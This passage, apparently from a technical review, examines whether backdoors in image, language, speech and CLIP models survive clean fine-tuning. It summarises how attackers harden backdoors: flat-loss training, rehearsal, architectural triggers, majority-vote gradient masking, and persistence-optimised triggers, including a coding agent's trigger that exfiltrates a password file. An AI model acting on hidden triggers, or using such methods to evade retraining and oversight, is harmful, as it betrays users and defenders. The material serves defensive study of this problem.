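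The attack by Guo and colleagues needs control of only one task. It puts the backdoor in the neurons that matter most for that task, which later training tends to preserve. In a test over five tasks, the weights of such neurons changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. When they put the backdoor in random neurons instead, the backdoor loss rose sharply from the second task onwards. This is good evidence that the backdoor lasts because of its location, and not just because of the strength of the attack.

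With one continual-learning method, the attack averaged a 90% attack success rate (ASR) over the five tasks, while the three ordinary attacks averaged 73% to 75%. Across two networks, three datasets and six continual-learning methods, the attack's ASR never fell below 82%.

Some of these methods penalise changes to important weights, and Chen and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to preserve accuracy while removing watermarks. A defender who adds such a penalty to fine-tuning may therefore protect a backdoor that an attacker has stored in those weights. I-BAU, which trains the network against perturbations, also failed in the one continual-learning setting tested, though Guo and colleagues had adapted their attack to evade it. The defence lowered the ASR only from 90% to 88% and reduced clean accuracy from 83% to 79%.

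A third approach, and the most direct threat to standard fine-tuning, is for the attacker to simulate the defence in advance. Pham and colleagues first train a backdoored network in a way that favours flat regions of the loss. They then fine-tune it on clean data at a low learning rate, as a defender would, with a penalty against forgetting. They aim for weights that already fit clean data well and lie deep inside the region where the backdoor works. When a defender later fine-tunes the network, the gradients are small and the weights hardly change.

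On the traffic-sign data, BadNets' ASR after fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01 was 100% with this method, compared with 3.1% without it, and clean accuracy was 98%. The next table separates the effects of the two steps for BadNets on CIFAR-10, giving the ASR after standard fine-tuning at two rates, after distillation, and after FT-SAM, Zhu and colleagues' sharpness-aware defence.

| Attacker's training | Fine-tuning at 0.005 (%) | Fine-tuning at 0.01 (%) | Distillation (%) | FT-SAM (%) |
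|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Flat region only | 28.6 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Rehearsal only | 96.3 | 40.5 | 80.0 | 6.1 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Searching for a flat region protected the backdoor from FT-SAM but barely from standard fine-tuning, while rehearsal did the reverse. In tests by Wei and colleagues, flatness alone gave more protection against standard fine-tuning, so its benefit seems to depend on the training set-up.

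The hardening protected the backdoor less well on larger images. In a ten-class subset of ImageNet, fine-tuning at 0.01 cut the ASR of the hardened BadNets backdoor from 100% to 76.5%. The same fine-tuning eliminated the ordinary backdoor, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 90% to 51%.

The highest learning rate that Pham and colleagues gave the defender was 0.01, well below the rates of 0.05 to 0.5 that removed ordinary backdoors in other experiments. One of their results suggests that a higher rate could help. When they rehearsed without the penalty against forgetting, a rate of 0.005 left the ASR at 100%, but 0.01 reduced it to 7%. They did not test whether some higher rate would also sharply reduce the ASR of a fully hardened backdoor.

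D3, which is distance-based, is another possible defence, since it worked on backdoors in flat regions. But Wei and colleagues did not test it against a rehearsed attack, so it may not work against one.

### Backdoors in the network's structure

An attacker who supplies the whole network can also change its architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes an added path that takes the original image directly to a fixed detector late in the network. When the detector finds a small checkerboard pattern, it sends large values into the following layers, which makes the classification fail. The detector has no trainable weights, so fine-tuning cannot change it.

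This attack makes the network give wrong answers, but the attacker cannot choose which ones. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on triggered images, where low accuracy means the backdoor works. On CIFAR-10, before any fine-tuning, accuracy was 10.0% on triggered images, the level of random guessing, and 80.2% on clean images.

They then compared three backdoors in a realistic case of transfer learning. The attacker trained each network on 19,829 photographs of German traffic signs, and the user fine-tuned it on 3,158 of Belgian signs in ten matching classes. One backdoor came from BadNets, one was built into the network's architecture, and one was "handcrafted", meaning the attacker edited a trained network's weights directly. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one epoch. BadNets faded slowly, and the architectural backdoor still worked after many epochs.

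Although the handcrafted backdoor was lost quickly, edited weights are not always fragile. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) edited the weights of pre-trained transformers so that the weights stored some examples from the user's fine-tuning data and kept them through thousands of training steps. Their purpose was to steal the data, not to cause wrong classifications.

The architectural backdoor survived even when the user discarded all the weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained networks from scratch on photographs of 12 celebrities, 50 times for each attack. BadNets and the handcrafted backdoor no longer had any effect, as expected. In networks with the architectural backdoor, the trigger still caused misclassification. One network identified everyone as Will Smith, and accuracy fell to chance, about an eighth of its normal level.

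Training can disable even a backdoor built into a network's architecture. If ordinary images sometimes set off the trigger detector, the trainable layers around it receive gradients and can learn to cancel its effect. Bober-Irizar and colleagues saw this in some of their designs. They also searched automatically for architectures with backdoors, but nearly all the backdoors they found had small effects and disappeared within a few epochs. The exceptions used triggers that no real image could contain, such as negative pixel values.

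Since fine-tuning cannot remove a well-made architectural backdoor, the defender has to examine the network's structure. The attack needs an unusual connection from the input to a late layer, and a defender can reject any network that has one. Loading the weights into a trusted copy of the standard architecture should also remove this backdoor, because its detector has no weights of its own. Both defenses are harder to apply to networks designed by automatic search, because their connections look irregular anyway.

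The attacker may also add the backdoor after the defender has finished fine-tuning. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes attacks in which a compromised compiler, the program that converts a network to run on a particular device, inserts the backdoor during conversion. No amount of fine-tuning the original network would prevent this.

It is unclear how common such backdoors are. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on the sharing site Hugging Face and flagged problems in 51,700 models. Only some of these problems were structures that resemble architectural backdoors, and nobody has publicly shown that a trigger can activate any of them.

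### A proof of persistence

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used cryptography to construct a backdoor that clean data never activate. They imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a hidden component that checks each application for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If $h$ is the honest classifier, the bank receives

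$$\tilde{h}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's chosen answer} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature,} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The company can sign any application by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. Nobody without the key can feasibly produce a valid signature, so the bank's clean data will contain none. A simpler version replaces the signature with an $n$-bit checksum, which an ordinary input passes with probability $2^{-n}$. The suggested $n$ is about 2,000.

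Fine-tuning affects the hidden component as it affects the two-weight classifier of the previous section when $t = 0$. The component always outputs zero on clean inputs. If it ends in a ReLU or a threshold neuron, which outputs only 0 or 1, small changes to its weights leave that output at zero, so the gradient for those weights is zero and gradient descent on clean data doesn't change them. Dormant neurons in an ordinary poisoned network may still respond to a few clean images, but the security of the signature rules that out here.

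Goldwasser and colleagues present this reasoning informally. Their formal theorem concerns a different construction and has a stronger conclusion. It applies to any network $N$ made of threshold neurons, with or without a backdoor. An attacker can convert $N$ into a network $N'$ that gives the same output for every input and satisfies

$$\nabla_w\, \ell\big(N'_w(x)\big) = 0 \qquad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every loss } \ell .$$

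In the proof, $N'$ contains three copies of $N$ and outputs their majority vote. Changing one weight in a copy affects only that copy, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the weights that count the votes don't alter the result either. A gradient measures the effect of changing each weight on its own, so every entry is zero. Gradient descent therefore leaves the network unchanged, including any backdoor.

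The persistence theorem is consistent with Li and colleagues' proof that fine-tuning removes backdoors. Their proof uses a bowl-shaped loss, whose gradient is zero only at the best weights for clean data. In the persistence theorem, the attacker chooses a network for which the gradient is zero at the delivered weights on any data.

The theorem assumes that the attacker builds the network and delivers it to the user. Someone who can only poison training data cannot add a signature check or combine three copies by majority vote, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a BadNets or Blended backdoor to survive. Ordinary image classifiers also use neurons whose output changes gradually, so a majority vote would not make all their gradients vanish.

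The protection covers only gradients that depend on the network's output. Adding random noise to all the weights, as *Fine-Pruning* suggests, could change two copies at once and alter the vote. The construction would also be easy to notice during fine-tuning, because the loss on clean data would never improve. The signature backdoor is harder to notice this way, because the part of the network that does the normal classification can still learn.

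A user who can only query the network cannot feasibly detect the signature backdoor, but a user who can examine the network's weights and structure might. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors in simpler networks that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect even with full access to the network. They leave open whether those backdoors can survive gradient descent.

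One proposed partial remedy is to leave the weights unchanged and average the network's answers over several noisy copies of each input. A small change to the input then has little effect on the average, so the backdoor stops working if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. But more noise makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

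## Clean fine-tuning of language, speech and vision-language models

Defenders fine-tune image classifiers on clean data specifically to remove backdoors. Users of large pre-trained models fine-tune them anyway, to adapt them to a task, usually without suspecting a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor built from another developer's model, Kimi K2.5, with several further stages of training. If such routine training reliably removed backdoors, users would need no special defence.

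### What changes at this scale

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Developers pre-train it on a huge general collection of text and then adapt it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it on example prompts paired with the desired responses. The loss is the same cross-entropy used for image classifiers, with the next token as the class.

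The fine-tuning data are scarcer and less like the original data than in the image experiments. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pre-trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens, so the usual 5% clean set would hold 13 billion tokens. A user typically has a few thousand examples of one task. Clean training mainly changes how a network handles inputs that overlap with the clean data, so fine-tuning on program code may have little effect on a trigger in film reviews.

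Random crop and Cutout have no direct counterpart in text, where deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and deleting a line can break a program. Methods of altering text exist, but in the experiment described earlier they mostly helped preserve accuracy.

Many users also train only a small part of the model. With LoRA, introduced earlier, they train only a correction $BA$ to each frozen weight matrix $W$:

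$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 16, $B$ is 4,096×16 and $A$ is 16×4,096. Together they have 131,072 weights, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W$. The correction can cancel a backdoor's effect because the model adds it to $W$, but it can change $W$ in at most 16 independent directions. The frozen weights still contain the backdoor, so it returns if the user switches the correction off or replaces it with one for another task. None of the experiments below compares LoRA with full fine-tuning as a repair, so it is unclear how much these limits matter in practice.

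### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to backdoors that survive safety training. Its models inserted security flaws into code when a trigger was present. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary, the models kept doing so after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is trained to make high-reward attempts more likely.

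Zhan and colleagues tested a later, more ordinary case, in which a developer turns a backdoored model into a software-engineering agent that edits and runs code. The trigger, a particular comment in the code, made the agent issue a command that sends a password file to the attacker. The developer first ran 3,000 steps of SFT on 5,000 clean records of successfully completed tasks, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning on other programming tasks. The table gives the ASR, measured on 100 unfinished tasks that contained the trigger.

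| Model | At release (%) | After SFT (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100 | 7 | 8 |

SFT did nearly all of the removal. Reinforcement learning left the remaining backdoor almost unchanged, and in some tests the ASR rose. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in a task, the ASR rose from 6% to 12% in the 30B model, but with only 100 test cases, a difference of six cases could be due to chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, whose datasets partly overlapped, the ASR rose from 51% to 70% in the 7B model. That rise is harder to attribute to the choice of test cases, but Zhan and colleagues do not know what caused the increases or whether they would recur.

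The two stages may have had different results mainly because the weights could change far less during reinforcement learning than during SFT. The learning rate was 0.00005 in SFT and at most 0.0000005 in reinforcement learning. Summed over all steps, the rates come to 0.15 for SFT and less than 0.000075 for reinforcement learning, at least 2,000 times less. The experiment therefore does not show what reinforcement learning would do to a backdoor at a higher rate or over a longer run.

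Even a low ASR matters for an agent that can act on its own. With the trigger at the earliest point, the 7B model still issued the malicious command in 2 of 100 cases after both stages. If an attacker could place the trigger in 50 tasks and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%.

Planting the backdoor in the 30B model cut the number of benchmark tasks it could solve from 101 to 20 out of 300, and neither stage of clean training restored its performance. A developer who knew what the original model could do would probably have rejected the backdoored one.

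### Backdoors prepared for further training

The agents in the table had an ordinary backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* compares ordinary backdoors with one whose trigger the attacker optimised to survive fine-tuning. The attacker planted each backdoor in a model that labels film-review sentences as positive or negative, and the trigger made the model refuse to answer. The user then fine-tuned the model in two rounds, a clean-up round on clean film-review sentences and a second round on a mix of more clean sentences, programming exercises and mathematical word problems. The table gives the ASR at release and after each round.

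| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | LLaMA3.2-1B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words as trigger | 100 / 70 / under 30 | 46 / 0 / 0 | 87 / 4 / 2 |
| Trigger optimised for strength | 100 / 91 / 15 | 100 / 4 / 17 | 100 / 77 / 29 |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69 / 48 / 51 | 53 / 54 / 52 | 49 / 53 / 55 |
| Trigger optimised for persistence | 100 / 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

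Rare-word triggers work like the corner patch of BadNets, and fine-tuning on clean data nearly removed that backdoor from the two larger models. Its initial ASR was also lower in those models, at 46% and 87%, which may have made it easier to remove. The backdoor made by editing weights never had a very high ASR, but fine-tuning hardly reduced it. In the 1.5B model, the ASR of the backdoor optimised for strength fell to 4% after the first round and then rose to 17%, although the fine-tuning data contained no triggered examples, so the low ASR after one round did not mean the backdoor was gone.

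The optimised trigger kept 99% to 100% of its initial success in all three models. It kept 100% when the attacker tied it to mathematical problems instead of film reviews, and when the user fine-tuned on a closely related task with five grades of sentiment. However, the attack reduced the 1.5B model's accuracy. After the second round, the model solved 41% of the mathematical problems, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor.

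These models are small, and the result does not carry over fully to coding agents. When Zhan and colleagues adapted the same attack to the 7B agent, the ASR after SFT was 52%, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor on the same data. They also developed a stronger preparation, which the attacker applies before releasing the model. In the main version of the experiment, it raised the ASR after SFT from 8% to 21% in the 3B agent, from 20% to 74% in the 7B agent and from 7% to 37% in the 30B agent. Reinforcement learning changed these figures by at most two percentage points. The preparation was a rank-16 LoRA correction merged into the weights, so a correction this small is enough to change how well a backdoor survives.

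Some developers want backdoors to persist. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors for useful purposes, such as refusing dangerous requests or proving who owns a model. They report that these backdoors resist tampering in four language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

### Backdoors planted during pre-training

Most of these attackers add the backdoor to a finished model. Souly and colleagues studied an attacker who can only place documents on the public web and wait for developers to collect them. Training on 250 poisoned documents made models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents are 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest model trained on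 more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

Image backdoors planted at low poisoning rates often resist clean training, so an attack that succeeds at such a low rate might too. Souly and colleagues tested this on a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from the middle of its pre-training and added poisoned text until the ASR was close to 100%. They then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the ASR fell slowly.

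How slowly the ASR fell during clean training depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed the poison into the earlier training batches, even though every mixture had reached nearly the same ASR. With one mixture, the ASR fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps. They compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which features make a backdoor last. Similarly, two image classifiers with the same trigger and a similar ASR can respond very differently to the same repair.

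The clean data in this test came from the original pre-training collection, so it matched the original data, an advantage that a company adapting the finished model does not have. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic SFT and safety training. They cite *Persistent Pretraining Poisoning of LLMs*, which suggests that a gibberish backdoor can survive such training in models with up to 7 billion weights.

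### Which clean data remove a backdoor

More training on the same examples soon stops helping. Zhan and colleagues continued the SFT of their 7B agent for another 3,100 steps on the original 5,000 records, and the ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. From there, 800 more steps on the same records left it at 16%, while 3,100 steps on 4,871 new records of the same kind reduced it to 2%. The novelty of the records may explain the difference, since a model that already fits its training examples gets only small gradients from them. But the new records came from unsuccessful attempts and the two runs differed in length, which may also have contributed.

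Familiar data can even protect a backdoor, as happened with the optimised trigger in the film-review experiment. When the user trained the 1.5B model on programming and mathematics alone, the ASR fell to 67% and accuracy on film reviews fell to 81%. Mixing clean film-review sentences into the training raised accuracy to 88%, but the ASR was 100%. Freezing part of the weights preserved the ASR and kept accuracy at 95%, but the model solved only 10% of the programming exercises instead of 46%. The attacker had designed the trigger so that learning the film-review task would also reinforce the backdoor, which means that the clean examples a defender would most naturally choose help to preserve it.

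In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in two speech models, using a particular person's natural voice as the trigger. Whenever that person spoke, the model wrote "I am hacked" instead of a transcript. The attacker needs two minutes of real recordings of the person, extended with cloned speech, and does nothing after releasing the model. The two models were Whisper-medium, which only transcribes speech, and the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that also takes audio as input.

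They then fine-tuned both models on clean recordings with correct transcripts. VoxPopuli contains speeches from the European Parliament and was not used in the attack. VoxCeleb contains recordings of celebrities, and the attacker had taken the target's voice from it. The table gives the share of new recordings of the target that still activated the backdoor.

| Model | Target speaker | Before (%) | VoxPopuli (%) | VoxCeleb without the target (%) | VoxCeleb with the target (%) |
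|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | Dev Patel | 55.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Whisper-medium | Naomi Watts | 66.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Dev Patel | 41.8 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Naomi Watts | 50.9 | 45.7 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

Fine-tuning on any of the datasets was enough to remove the backdoor from Whisper. In the Qwen model, fine-tuning on VoxPopuli reduced the average attack success rate only from about 46% to 32%. VoxCeleb worked better for both speakers, which fits the idea that repair data should resemble the data used in the attack. Two speakers are too few to show why Naomi Watts's backdoor was harder to remove, and the experiment does not isolate what makes Qwen more resistant than Whisper.

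The last column resembles the ideal repair of an image classifier, because recordings of the target contain the trigger and are paired with correct transcripts. A company could make this repair by accident if it fine-tuned a speech model on recordings of its staff and the attacker had targeted one of those employees.

### When clean data strengthen the poison

In one recent experiment, adding clean data created a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. An ordinary copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists, which contained no German words, never answered in German. When they trained another copy on these lists plus 100,000 clean lists written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael,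 but still answered other users in English. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so the extra steps were not the cause.

The same thing happened in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues put a patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them "7". After fine-tuning on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of patched test images of those four digits as "7". Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the fine-tuning data raised the rate to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead reduced it to 6.2%.

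Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so training can attribute the hidden behaviour to either, and it tends to choose the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone does not lead to the behaviour, which leaves the trigger. If $L$ is the share of the behaviour that the model shows when it sees the trigger,

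$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}} .$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is 1 if the clean examples match the poisoned task and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 matching clean ones.

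Clarke and colleagues trained on clean and poisoned data together, so the poisoned examples kept teaching the model to link Michael with German. This does not show that clean fine-tuning strengthens a backdoor. In a repair, the poison is no longer in the training data, and clean examples alone do not teach the model that link, although an attacker can prepare an existing backdoor so that clean training reinforces it. The danger is for someone who adds clean data to a collection that still contains hidden poison, perhaps after testing the suspicious part alone and finding it harmless.

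The training method also affected the result. In another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the backdoor formed with LoRA at every rank from 1 to 64. It also formed with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, but in most of those runs it disappeared in later epochs. These runs all used poisoned data, so they do not show that full fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor better than LoRA does.

### The accuracy cost in CLIP

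Removing a backdoor from a large model can damage abilities that the repair data do not cover. The clearest measurements of this damage are of CLIP, which is trained on captioned images to give each image a representation close to its caption's. CLIP can then classify an image without further training by comparing it with a short description of each class.

In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in two sizes of CLIP using 500,000 image-caption pairs from a public web collection. They put a trigger on 1,500 of the images (0.3%) and gave those images captions containing "banana". As one of the repairs, they fine-tuned the model on 100,000 other pairs from the same collection with CLIP's usual loss. The table gives ImageNet accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) before and after this repair.

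| Attack | Smaller model: accuracy (%) | Smaller model: ASR (%) | Larger model: accuracy (%) | Larger model: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 61.7 → 51.4 | 84.5 → 13.7 | 74.9 → 69.7 | 99.9 → 58.0 |
| Blended | 61.4 → 51.8 | 99.7 → 2.0 | 74.8 → 69.3 | 99.9 → 14.3 |
| WaNet | 61.3 → 51.6 | 93.1 → 0.05 | 74.8 → 70.7 | 99.8 → 37.7 |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the smaller model's backdoors but lowered its accuracy by about ten points. The larger model lost only about five points, but many more of its backdoors survived. BadCLIP, an attack designed for this kind of model, still had an ASR of 93.3% in the larger model after fine-tuning. The learning rate was 0.00001, ten times the rate used to plant the backdoors, so a very small rate does not explain why they survived.

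The BadNets repair also lowered the smaller model's accuracy on other tasks, from 63.8% to 52.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 63.2% to 56.5% on SUN397, a set of photographs of places. Standard fine-tuning usually lowers an image classifier's accuracy by less than three points, but those classifiers do only one task, and the clean data comes from that task. CLIP learned its abilities from a far larger and more varied dataset, and the 100,000 web captions used for the repair don't exercise most of them.

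Another repair by Abdelraheem and colleagues indicates that removing the backdoor need not cost this much. They trained the backdoored model briefly on 1,500 triggered images with the attacker's caption, recorded how the weights changed, and subtracted a multiple of that change:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{more triggered training}} - \theta_{\text{backdoored}})$$

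$\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. For BadNets in the smaller model, the ASR fell to 0.4%, with 59.3% accuracy on ImageNet and about 64% on CIFAR-100. The mismatch between the repair data and the pre-training data therefore probably caused most of the damage in the clean fine-tuning.

The subtraction requires triggered images, which a defender normally doesn't have. Using a trigger reconstructed from the model itself worked about as well against BadNets in the smaller model, but left an attack success rate (ASR) of 15.3% in the larger one. The reconstruction method also fails to detect BadCLIP.

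### Model size and the strength of the attack

Larger models do not consistently retain backdoors better than smaller ones. The larger CLIP model did, and Souly and colleagues report the same of the models in *Sleeper Agents*. But the rare-word trigger survived clean fine-tuning best in the smallest language model, and among the coding agents the 30B model had the lowest ASR after SFT. The models differ in architecture, training and how well they had learned the backdoor, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of size.

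The backdoor's strength at release is a better predictor of whether it survives fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues made versions of the 7B agent with backdoors of different strengths, keeping the clean and backdoor gradients almost unrelated. They measured strength by the backdoor loss, which can keep falling after the ASR has reached 100%. After the same SFT, the ASR was 23% in the weakest versions and up to 95% in the strongest. A user who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether the backdoor is weak or strong.
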